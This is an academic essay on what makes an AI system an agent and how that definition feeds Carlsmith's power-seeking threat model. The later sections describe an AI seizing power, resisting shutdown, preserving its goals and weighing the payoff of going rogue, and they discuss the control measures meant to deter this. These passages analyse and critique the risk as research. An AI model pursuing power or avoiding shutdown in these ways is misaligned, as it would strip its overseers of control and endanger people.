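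In recent versions the agent gives each plan a score, its *expected free energy*, and favours plans with low scores. For a plan π and a future moment, *Mind Dreamer* (2026) writes the score as

*G*(π) = − *I*(*s*; *o* | π) − E[ln *p*(*o*)]

Here *s* is the state of the world, which the agent may not be able to see, and *o* is what it will observe. The first term measures how much the observation would reveal about the state. The second is an average over the observations the agent expects if it follows the plan. It uses *p*(*o*), a probability distribution that represents the agent's preferences by giving desired observations high probability. A plan therefore scores well if it is informative and leads to observations the agent prefers.

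*Active Inference with People* (2026) shows that the second term is the same as expected utility if the reward for an outcome is the logarithm of its preferred probability. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* does the reverse, converting rewards into preferences with a softmax function, which makes an outcome's preferred probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its scaled reward.

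Suppose that 10 of the travel system's points equal one unit on the logarithmic scale. Apart from a constant that is the same for both flights, the direct flight then scores 6.0 on preferences and the connecting flight 5.5. The connecting flight's punctuality is harder to predict, so finding out whether it is late is worth 0.65 units, compared with 0.33 for the direct flight. Adding this information term narrows the gap, but the direct flight still scores higher, at 6.33 to 6.15.

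Suppose that 20 points equal one unit. The preference scores fall to 3.0 for the direct flight and 2.75 for the connecting flight, but the value of the information doesn't change, so the connecting flight scores higher overall, 3.40 to 3.33. The agent chooses the connecting flight partly because it is less reliable. An agent that maximised expected utility would choose the direct flight on either scale.

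Wilson and colleagues demonstrate the same interest in information with a simulated maze. The agent can go left or right, where it will find either cheese or a shock and cannot leave, or it can first visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. It could plan only one step ahead, so it could not foresee that the cue would help it find the cheese. Visiting the cue was still the best choice because it provided one bit of information.

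Visiting the cue also gave the agent more control over what it would observe. It had two distinguishable options at the start, three after visiting the cue, and only one if it went straight to the left or right. An active inference agent may therefore gain options even when it isn't seeking them to serve its objectives. But this depends on its preferences. Wilson and colleagues note that an agent that preferred to keep seeing the same thing would go straight into the trap.

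An active inference agent may not evaluate outcomes at all. *Hierarchical Active Inference* describes the theory as not representing an outcome's value separately, because prior beliefs already include it. Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that one state cannot be both a belief and a desire. Someone reaching for a mug has to represent both where her hand is and where she wants it to be. If her hand is moved by a prediction that it is already on the mug, she must ignore evidence that it isn't there yet. But people can monitor and correct a reaching movement as they make it.

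In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum argue that the dispute conflates two theories. In the older one, which they call optimistic, the agent stubbornly predicts good outcomes and acts to make its predictions true. It has no desires apart from these predictions. The paper cites Colin Klein's objection to this view. The prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" can drive action only if it resists contrary evidence, but the agent also needs to revise it on learning that the water is contaminated. An agent with separate desires can stop wanting that water.

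The newer theory uses expected free energy and separates beliefs from preferences. It represents the agent's beliefs about how the world works in two matrices, A and B, and its preferences in a third, C. An agent that prefers to see red can explore an entirely blue world, learn that it is blue, and still prefer red. This agent has a world model and an evaluation, so it meets the same two conditions as Carlsmith's planner, though its evaluation also rewards information. In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) still considers the division between belief and desire unnecessary and treats desire as a form of inference.

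Even when preferences are separate from the world model, they can affect what the model learns. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, trained agents to cross a grid of nine squares from one corner to the opposite one. Six of the 256 plans would succeed. Agents given a definite target square for every step all reached the corner from the eighth attempt onwards, but kept to one route. Agents given only the final goal failed more often, but discovered all six routes and learned more about what their moves did, so those agents might cope better if one route were blocked.

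## Whether agency is judged by inner structure or by behaviour

A program that plans with a map could behave for years exactly like a table that stores the program's answers. A realist about agency thinks that whether a system is an agent depends on what happens inside it, and might call only the planning program an agent. An interpretivist thinks it depends on whether we can predict the system well by treating it as an agent, and would have to give the same verdict on the program and the table.

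### Dennett and List

The best-known interpretivist is the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its next move from the currents in its circuits, which Dennett calls taking the *physical stance*. It is far easier to take the *intentional stance*, which means assuming that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and expecting a move that makes sense given that goal and knowledge. Dennett defines an intentional system as anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way. A kitchen table is not an intentional system, because saying that it wants to stay where it is predicts nothing that its weight doesn't.

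In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) follows Dennett in holding that the intentional stance picks out objective patterns in behaviour, so agency is not a matter of opinion. On this view, being predictable by attributing beliefs and desires to a system is enough to make it an agent, whatever is inside it.

List expects many people to find this too interpretivist, and treats successful prediction and explanation as evidence of agency, not as its definition. A driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive, but being able to drive is not the same as having a licence. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because theories that assume it explain so much.

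List's larger question is whether an AI system could have free will, and he sets three conditions for it. The system must be an intentional agent, which pursues goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative courses of action, and its beliefs and desires must cause what it does. Strictly, only the first condition defines an intentional agent. But List argues that anyone who explains a system's behaviour by its goals already assumes that it has alternatives. For example, a political scientist who explains why people voted for one party assumes that they could have voted for another.

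The condition about causes tests for difference-making. List's intention to vote "yes" in a committee causes his arm to go up if the arm would have stayed down without the intention and would still have gone up with it in slightly different circumstances. The travel system whose server crashed fails this test for the same reason it failed Peacocke and Bishop's.

List's realism is therefore fairly mild, since it requires an agent to have beliefs and goals that affect its actions but doesn't require any particular algorithm. He thinks people who call an AI system "just" an algorithm are describing it at a lower level, as one could describe a voter by listing which neurons fired.

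Carlsmith uses a "close enough" test that doesn't require choosing between these views, although he later writes as if planners really do use models of the world. A realist and an interpretivist can both accept the test and still disagree about what would justify a prediction, especially a prediction about something the system has never done.

### Predicting what a system has never done

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised this problem in a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), an essay on Dennett's view. In arguments for catastrophic risk, an AI system will do something new once it is out in the world, and this will lead to human extinction. The usual explanation is that the system will be pursuing the wrong goal. But if having a goal only means being predictable from the intentional stance, the explanation depends on how far such predictions can be trusted.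 They may have been accurate so far, but only in situations that did not involve human extinction. Shah saw no reason, from the stance alone, to trust a prediction of extinction.

Suppose an assistant has answered ten thousand customer emails politely. One observer thinks it wants to help customers, and another thinks it wants high ratings. Both have predicted every email correctly, but they disagree about what it would do if it could edit the ratings database, and they can't determine who is right from its record. Shah thought that deciding would require something else, such as details of the system's mechanism, trends across many systems, or knowledge of which solutions training tends to favour.

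The reply was that an interpretivist can require her account of the system's goals to predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones. To build such an account, she would have to closely model the real causes of the behaviour, and so make assumptions about the system's architecture and training. On this view, those assumptions supplement the intentional stance without replacing it. The stance explains what people mean by an agent, and therefore what they need to establish about the mechanism.

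Shah agreed with this, and it seems right. Accepting it also means conceding most of what a realist wants to say about threat models. An interpretivist can keep Dennett's account of the word "agent", but her reasons for expecting a dangerous action that nobody has yet observed will have to come largely from how the system works.

### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agency partly by how a system would behave in unfamiliar situations. An agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Someone who looked only at what the rock does could mistake it for an agent.

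To test for this, Kenton and colleagues separate what happens from the rules that govern it. An *object-level variable* records what happens on one occasion. Each object-level variable has a *mechanism variable*, which determines how it depends on the other object-level variables.

Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle square of three, on ice. The object-level variables are the direction it chooses (*D*), the square where it ends up (*X*) and whether it gets some cheese (*U*). The mechanism for *X* is the chance that the mouse goes the way it chose instead of slipping the opposite way, which is 0.75. The mechanism for *U* is the chance that the cheese is on the right, which is 0.9. The mechanism for *D* is the mouse's decision rule. Its chances of getting the cheese are

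right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

and so it goes right.

The experimenter now changes one mechanism at a time, and each time lets the mouse play long enough to learn about the change. Moving the cheese once, without warning, would reveal nothing, because the mouse could not adapt. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the chances of getting it by going left and by going right swap, and the mouse starts going left. If the probability returns to 0.9 but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on its chosen side only a quarter of the time, the chances are again better on the left, and the mouse goes left. Its decision rule therefore depends on both the cheese and the ice.

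To find out whether the mouse cares about the cheese or about where it stands, the experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese the same on every square. The mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. The experimenter then makes the mouse land on a random square whatever it chooses. It stops responding to where the cheese is, which shows that it had responded because its choice could affect whether it got any. The experimenter concludes that *D* is a decision and that *U* is what the decision is for.

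Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the right answer under strong assumptions. The agent must always make the best available choice and settle ties consistently, and the experimenter must be able to alter every mechanism. With weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds the decisions but may also give false positives.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known what the heater would do, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The finished policy does not adapt, but training in a different world would have produced a different policy. They conclude that simple agents get much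 of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

This definition and Carlsmith's can disagree about the same system. Carlsmith counts MuZero as an agentic planner, but if the rules of its game changed after training, it would presumably keep planning with the old ones, so the trained program would fail the causal test. Language models are harder to classify. Their parameters are also frozen, but a language model told that two buttons have swapped functions may well press the other one. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people usually adapt when suitably informed, and the same reasoning seems to extend to a language model that does so.

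The test can also show what a system is trying to influence. Researchers had proposed rewarding recommendation systems for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, to discourage the systems from pushing users towards extreme opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually fit such a model to past users' behaviour. If recommendations changed people's opinions differently, the data would differ, and so would the model and the system's recommendations. The system would still be adapting to its influence on people, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

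### Measuring goal-directedness

Two members of that team also worked on MacDermott, Fox and colleagues' *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which goes back to Dennett's idea and turns it into a number. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is the extent to which assuming that a system pursues a given goal helps to predict what it does. For a policy π and a utility function *U*,

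MEG(π, *U*) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( ln π′(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*k*) ) ]

Here *d* is the system's choice, *s* is what it can observe and *k* is the number of options. The sum covers all its decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π. The candidates π′ are imaginary policies, one for each degree of success at pursuing *U*. Each is otherwise as random as possible, so using it assumes nothing about the system except how well it pursues *U*. MEG measures how much better the best of these candidates predicts the system's choices than pure guessing does.

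Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best candidate also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choice, which is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Giving each option a probability of 0.5 scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moved at random would have a goal-directedness of 0, and one that always went to the cheese would have 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also have 0.69, because its choices depend just as consistently on where the cheese is.

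MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score doesn't depend on the units of utility, and that it is zero for any goal the system can't affect. If the goal is unknown, an evaluator can search a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. They also prove that when a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome. An evaluator worried about a system's long-term goals can therefore look for evidence in how it pursues the nearer outcomes those goals depend on.

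The team tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. The agent's score fell towards zero as they made its moves more random. An optimal agent's score also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to four, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal. A search over possible utility functions still gave a high score, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if those in particular were its goal.

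A system's MEG score depends heavily on which outcomes the evaluator considers. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score if the "goal" may be its own actions, so measuring how far a language model is directed towards the text it writes would reveal very little. A system strongly directed towards an outcome the evaluator didn't consider may get a low score. MEG also measures prediction only in the situations where someone ran the system, so it is open to Shah's objection. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a goal may predict behaviour in one setting only because it correlates with the true goal there. They suggest that interventions like those in the causal test might distinguish the two goals, and that understanding the system's internal algorithm would help.

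### Looking inside a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behaviour and the internal activity of a single language model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers gave the model a text map of a grid and told it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes. The researchers used ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

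On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. The figure was 100% on open floors and 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating a grid, mirroring it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

The model also succeeded on every run where it had to fetch a key to open a door. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suspect that it had learned from its training data that keys usually mean progress in games. An observer taking the intentional stance would have to attribute to the model both a desire to reach the goal and a mild desire for keys.

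The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. A nonlinear probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but was much worse at recovering the walls.

The researchers used this decoded map to check whether the model's wrong moves would have been right if the map were accurate. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded one. Lu and colleagues showed that one can always invent a false model of the world that justifies an agent's bad choices. This map was decoded from the model's own activity, so it is better evidence than an invented one that the model was pursuing the goal with an inaccurate representation of the grid. Still, some of the agreement may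 be chance, because on an open floor two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to the goal. The decoded map also fitted the model's moves as a whole slightly less well than the real grid did, since about 83% of them were optimal on the map and 87% on the grid.

Other probes tested for plans. One predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60% after reasoning, perhaps because the model retained less of the map once it had decided what to do. Longer plans were harder to detect. The best probe got the first five moves exactly right only 7.3% of the time, though guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time.

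None of this proves the model chose its moves because of the map. In preliminary experiments, the researchers replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's choices only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Altering single layers at the points where the probes had detected the map had no effect. The map the probes found may therefore be partly inert, in Lepori and colleagues' sense. For a realist like List, who wants beliefs to affect action, the evidence is suggestive but incomplete.

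### Profiles instead of a verdict

Some writers describe a system's agency by how it scores on several scales, rather than simply classifying it as an agent or not. Dung uses five: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). The goal-directedness scale includes both sides of the dispute. Dennett's notion is at the bottom, and even bacteria meet it because they reliably avoid harmful substances. Higher up is "goal-directed control", which is very nearly what the model-and-evaluation definition requires.

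An animal acting from habit has learned only which actions tend to be rewarded. Psychologists can test for this by making a food unpleasant to an animal that has learned to press a lever for it. If the animal keeps pressing, it is probably acting from habit.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, with regulators in mind. AlphaGo scores 3, 1, 2 and 1 respectively, and a Waymo self-driving car scores 4, 4, 4 and 2. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning and autonomy. The first four amount to a world model, an evaluation and action on the result.

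None of these profiles has a scale for intention in the sense of commitment. Dung's "intentionality" is about reasons. A system could score well on his planning scale by making long-range predictions, even if it made a new plan at every step. Chai and Railton come closest, because their planner must carry out a sequence of actions over time while monitoring itself.

Goals that a system forms for itself appear mostly at the higher levels of agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve their highest level of goal complexity for systems that can generate their own goals without limit. Dung's highly autonomous system can develop goals that its designer did not deliberately give it, as a cat acquires new preferences over its life. For Chai and Railton, having goals is enough, wherever they come from.

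The profiles differ most over deliberation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include breaking a goal into subgoals and balancing them, which is deliberation about means, and they say that an agent need not have humanlike mental states. Chai and Railton include weighing the expected value of different actions, but leave self-reflection and regulating oneself by norms to "more sophisticated agency". Dung requires more of a system that acts for reasons. It must have beliefs, and may also have to recognise its reasons as reasons, reflect on them and accept or reject them. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that a system trained by model-based reinforcement learning already acts for reasons, because it represents facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals. Dung replies that what Butlin describes is only goal-directed control. However, Dung is unsure whether reflection is necessary or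 only one way for a system to make its reasons its own.

Profiles are most useful if a system can have some of these capacities without the others. Chai and Railton call their seven capacities a "functional kind", because together they enable a system to pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances. Dung thinks all his scales presuppose some minimal goal-directedness but are otherwise conceptually independent, so a system might be high on any one of them and low on the rest.

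A more radical argument from 2026 is that agency is not a *natural kind*, a category that reflects how the world is and not just what interests us. It is modelled on Derek Parfit's view that questions about whether someone is still the same person are really questions about other facts, such as how their memories and character connect over time. On this view, asking whether a system is an agent is likewise shorthand for asking how it makes decisions and acts on them. The shorthand works well for humans but may mislead us about AI, because people may assume that a true agent maximises a single utility function and that anything messier is an imperfect agent developing into one.

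A common defence of that assumption is the *money pump*. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with, but less money. However, avoiding money pumps implies having a utility function only if the agent can compare any two options. Someone choosing a career might rank success as a writer above failure as a writer, and success as a lawyer above failure as a lawyer, but have no view on whether a successful writer's life is better than a successful lawyer's. Nobody can pump money out of this person as long as they refuse every trade that isn't a clear improvement.

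Critics answered that a concept can count as a natural kind if it is useful enough in science, as many biological concepts are, and that plenty of accounts of agency don't involve utility maximisation. Carlsmith's definition is one such account, so the argument they were answering does little to weaken it. That argument is more effective against assuming that a system has all the traits associated with agency once it has been shown to be an agent. In people, planning well, sticking to a plan and reflecting on whether it is worthwhile usually go together. They need not go together in AI systems, so someone who has shown that a system plans well still has to check for the other two.

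## How threat models use the definition

Planning well does not by itself make a system dangerous. AlphaGo is an agentic planner, but its world model covers only the Go board, so it can't work out that more computing power would help it win or that someone might switch it off. Carlsmith's threat model therefore adds two other properties to agentic planning.

A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power when done extremely well, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It need not beat people at everything, and it may consist of many smaller systems. It has *strategic awareness* if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. Such a system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to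 stop people turning it off, and it would use that prediction when planning. A language model that can describe a coup in detail but never uses this knowledge to choose its actions is not strategically aware, because its knowledge is inert, like many of the maps that Lepori and colleagues found in language models.

### The six premises

Carlsmith calls a system with all three properties an APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware). His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. In 2021 he gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

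| Premise | Estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage in total. | 65% |
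| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He described the numbers as subjective and unstable, and the first depended on forecasts of AI progress that are now more than five years old, so they are most useful as a record of where he had doubts.

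The definition of agentic planning first matters in the second premise. Carlsmith expected people to build planners mainly because planners are useful. Running a company or a series of experiments means choosing actions for their results, often with little room for trial and error. Training a general planner might also be the most efficient way to automate many different tasks, and planning could emerge in a system that developers trained for something else, such as predicting text. He gave the premise a 20% chance of being false, mainly because most of this work might not need planners. He thought claims of the form "humans use this ability for the task, so AI will need it too" had a poor record. For example, the self-driving cars of 2021 had little broad understanding of what was going on, which one might have expected driving to require.

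Dividing the work among simpler systems does not necessarily avoid the problem. A company that wanted to automate its chief executive's planning might use one system to propose plans and another to predict their effect on earnings. A third could predict whether a panel of people would consider each plan legal and ethical, and a fourth could split the chosen plan into tasks. Together, these systems would plan in pursuit of earnings even if none of them was individually trying to raise earnings.

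### From planning to power

Suppose an AI system runs an electrical grid and its designers want it to supply two towns. During certain storms, a problem with its objectives leads it to supply only one. Carlsmith calls this *misaligned* behaviour because the designers did not intend it and it comes from the system's objectives, not from incompetence. The blackout may do a lot of harm, but engineers can take the system offline and repair it. This would be much harder if the system had hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or had made itself impossible to remove. A nuclear meltdown contaminates the surrounding land, but the contamination does not try to stop people from cleaning it up. The threat model therefore focuses on power-seeking.

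The grid system might seek power because power is useful for many things. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, agents with widely different final goals would find many of the same means useful. Among these means, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. Carlsmith points to an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them. Both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps around them, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them.

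Carlsmith's definition has to support the following inference. Suppose that

(a) a system is planning in pursuit of a problematic objective,

(b) power would serve that objective in the system's situation, and

(c) the system's world model is good enough to show this.

Then, by default, we should expect the system to seek power.

Both halves of the definition support this prediction. The evaluation gives the system a reason to prefer outcomes in which it has power, and the world model shows it how to reach them. The prediction could still fail if a strategically aware grid system never considered plans that involve gaining power, perhaps because its training had discouraged them. Carlsmith thinks this would be good but hard to arrange, because the system would have to plan with a broad model of the world while consistently overlooking power, one of the most useful things in it.

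People are an obvious counterexample, since they plan and understand power but few try to dominate others. Carlsmith replies that most people wouldn't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, so they do seek power when it is easy enough to get. This seems right, but it also means that (a), (b) and (c) are not sufficient, because whether a planner seeks power depends on what it would have to give up or risk to get it.

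One could try to make the argument without mentioning agency. If a system brings about a certain outcome in many complicated situations, we might expect it to do so in a new situation too, where this might involve gaining power. Carlsmith considers this version but thinks the argument is stronger with planning. Without planning, the argument depends on whether the old behaviour carries over to the new situation, which was Rohin Shah's worry about predictions from the intentional stance. Planning gives us a reason to expect that the system will still bring about the outcome, because a planner can find new ways to reach its objective by predicting the results of its actions, even if training never rewarded those actions.

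### The 2025 conditions

In 2025 Carlsmith returned to the argument in a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem. He admits that he left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work, and sets out what must be true for an AI to *go rogue*, which means to seek power in problematic and unintended ways.

Four of the conditions concern agency. First, the system must be able to make plans, choose between them and execute them. Second, planning must drive its behaviour in the case at hand, which rules out a language model that only writes a business plan when asked. Third, it must carry its plans through, which is close to requiring intentions. People often fail to do this, for example when they resolve to go to the gym every day and soon stop. Fourth, it must consider a plan that involves going rogue.

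Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons why a system might not consider such a plan. An honest employee may never have thought of embezzling money, and would reject the idea at once if she did. A burglar without scruples may never have thought of robbing the elderly man next door, but would do it if the idea occurred to him. Relying on the second reason is much riskier, because the system would carry out the plan if it ever thought of it.

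Two conditions concern motivation. The system must care, at least a little, about how its actions affect the world, and it must care about a period long enough for it to gain power and then use it. Hacking into extra computers might help with a coding task, but there may be no time for it if the task is due in ten minutes. Helping a company grow over five years leaves plenty of time.

Carlsmith thought the AI agents of 2025 already met the first three agency conditions and cared about consequences, at least in weak forms. He found it harder to say whether they considered going rogue or looked far enough ahead.

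### When an attempt would pay

Even a system that meets all these conditions may have better things to do than seize power. Carlsmith compares its best plan for going rogue with its best alternative, using the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. If she succeeds, she gets about $10 million but has to live on the run under a false name. Her choice depends on how likely she is to succeed and on four other factors:

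- *satisfaction*: how much she likes her ordinary option, which is to keep doing her job
- *ambition*: how much she wants what success would bring, in the circumstances in which she would have it
- *inhibition*: how much she dislikes what she would have to do to succeed, such as lying and stealing
- *failure aversion*: how much she wants to avoid trying and failing

Some illustrative numbers show how these interact. They are not Carlsmith's, and he does not assume that an AI calculates expected values this strictly. Suppose that success is worth 100 to her, her inhibition is 30, failure would cost her 80, and her ordinary job is worth 10. His framework counts inhibition as part of the path to success, so at a 0.5 chance of success the attempt is worth

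0.5 × (100 − 30) − 0.5 × 80 = −5

and she keeps her job. At a 0.9 chance of success it is worth

0.9 × (100 − 30) − 0.1 × 80 = 55

and she steals the money. She changes her mind at a chance of 0.6, where the attempt is worth exactly as much as the job. Her goals and scruples are the same throughout. If lying would bother her even when the theft failed, her inhibition would count in both cases, and the attempt would be worth −20 at the lower chance and 52 at the higher one.

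The example also shows which precautions would work. If her chance of success is 0.9, the company could deter her by making her job worth more than 55 to her, or by somehow raising her inhibition above 80. Harsher punishment would achieve little, because the harm to her from failing would have to exceed 530. Better security would be far more effective, because she would not try once her chance of success fell below 0.6.

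Carlsmith calls changing what a system wants *motivation control*, and changing what it can do *option control*. He thinks AI safety work has focused too much on extremes, such as an AI that people could trust with any amount of power, or security that would hold however bad the AI's motives were. Societies use both kinds of control to prevent crime, by making theft difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

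Much of the classic writing on AI risk describes a superintelligent system that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. This simplifies the system's calculation, because failure is so unlikely that how bad it would be hardly matters. Inhibitions matter less too, because a system that refuses to lie can probably find a way to take over without doing anything it counts as lying. In the example, the employee would compare 100 with 10, and even a prize worth 11 would be enough. Such a system would therefore take power even if power were only slightly useful to it.

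Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, though not obvious, that the first superintelligent agent would be in this position if progress were extremely fast. Other AI systems almost as capable would already exist, and people could use them to improve security and monitor the new one. But people would then depend on those systems, which might cooperate with one another or go rogue separately. An argument about many systems needs further premises. If the systems are supposed to act together, for instance, it needs a reason why cooperating would be in their interests, since each would have to share any power they gained.

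### Whether power is useful enough

Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means would help with a wide range of goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this does not follow, and that the inferred claim would be too weak to support Carlsmith's conclusion even if it were true. Many agents would have to pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad has many uses for money, for example, but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point about countries. A state may seek power without trying to obliterate its competitors, partly because it may care somewhat about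 the people who live in them.

A misaligned AI might not have these scruples, but Thorstad points out that misalignment comes in degrees, and that an AI which valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous one would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed the harm. He accepts that training can produce unintended goals, as when an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves and kept collecting them while ignoring the chests. But he doubts that anything so crude would happen to a system with a broad understanding of human knowledge and morality. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up its research.

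This is weak evidence, because it concerns a model's answers about what it would do. Carlsmith had already observed that an advanced system will probably understand what people want, and that the difficulty is getting the system to pursue it. The language model Arghal and colleagues studied could presumably have explained that a key is useless without a door, but it sometimes picked up a useless key anyway. That failure is very small, though, and Thorstad is right that nobody has shown how such failures would grow into a willingness to disempower humanity.

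Other researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. As a small example, suppose a patient agent must choose between being shut down permanently and entering a room where it can stay in either of two places forever. The values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Shutdown is best in two of them, so the agent avoids it in the other four. If the room had 99 places, the agent would avoid shutdown under 99% of the assignments. The theorem generalises this idea. For most ways of shuffling rewards among states, an action that leaves more options open is at least as likely to be the best one.

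Thorstad replies that developers don't choose an AI's goals by shuffling them, so a count of possible goals is weak evidence of how any actual system will behave. He also imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland had ten states and the room still had two, the best outcome would be in Dreamland under ten twelfths of the assignments. Developers could then solve the shutdown problem by telling their systems about Dreamland, which is absurd. A sensible agent would regard all the ways of counting sheep as much the same, but then the number of states isn't a good guide to what agents want, and the original argument about shutdown fails too.

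An agent might also avoid shutdown without trying to take over the world. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents who want to keep their options open will accumulate resources at others' expense. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that agents with randomly chosen desires are biased towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom expected, but also towards choices that leave less to chance. "Biased" here means only that they make such choices more often than they would by picking an option at random. For plans to gain power, the biases conflict. An agent is biased towards an early step that opens up more choices later, because that step belongs to more of its possible plans, but it is biased against those plans because they are less predictable. Gallow has no view on which bias would be stronger in a particular case. Thorstad reports Gallow arguing that disempowering humanity might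 even reduce the agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but that the claim may not predict much, because one often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it ultimately wants. For example, moving to a capital city gives a politician more power, but probably not a farmer. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal.

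These critics have refuted the step from "power would be useful" to "the system will seize it", but they have not shown that capable planners would leave power alone. Inhibition, in Carlsmith's sense, stops Thorstad from robbing a bank. The employee in the numerical example also had scruples but stole the money once the theft became easy enough. Whether an AI would seize power depends on how strong its scruples are compared with what it could gain, which cannot be inferred from the theorem or the definition of agency.

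### Whether the definition is too weak

One could object that Carlsmith's definition is too weak to support his worry. If so much depends on a system's goals, scruples and opportunities, knowing that it is an agent may seem to tell us very little. The travel system that books flights, for example, meets the definition, but nobody should fear it.

An account from 2020 asks for more. It divides goal-directed agency into six traits, all of them matters of degree:

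- *self-awareness*: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world
- *planning*: it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones
- *consequentialism*: it chooses between them by the value of their outcomes
- *scale*: its choices are sensitive to effects that are far away or far in the future
- *coherence*: the whole system works towards the plan it judges best
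- *flexibility*: it adapts its plans as circumstances change

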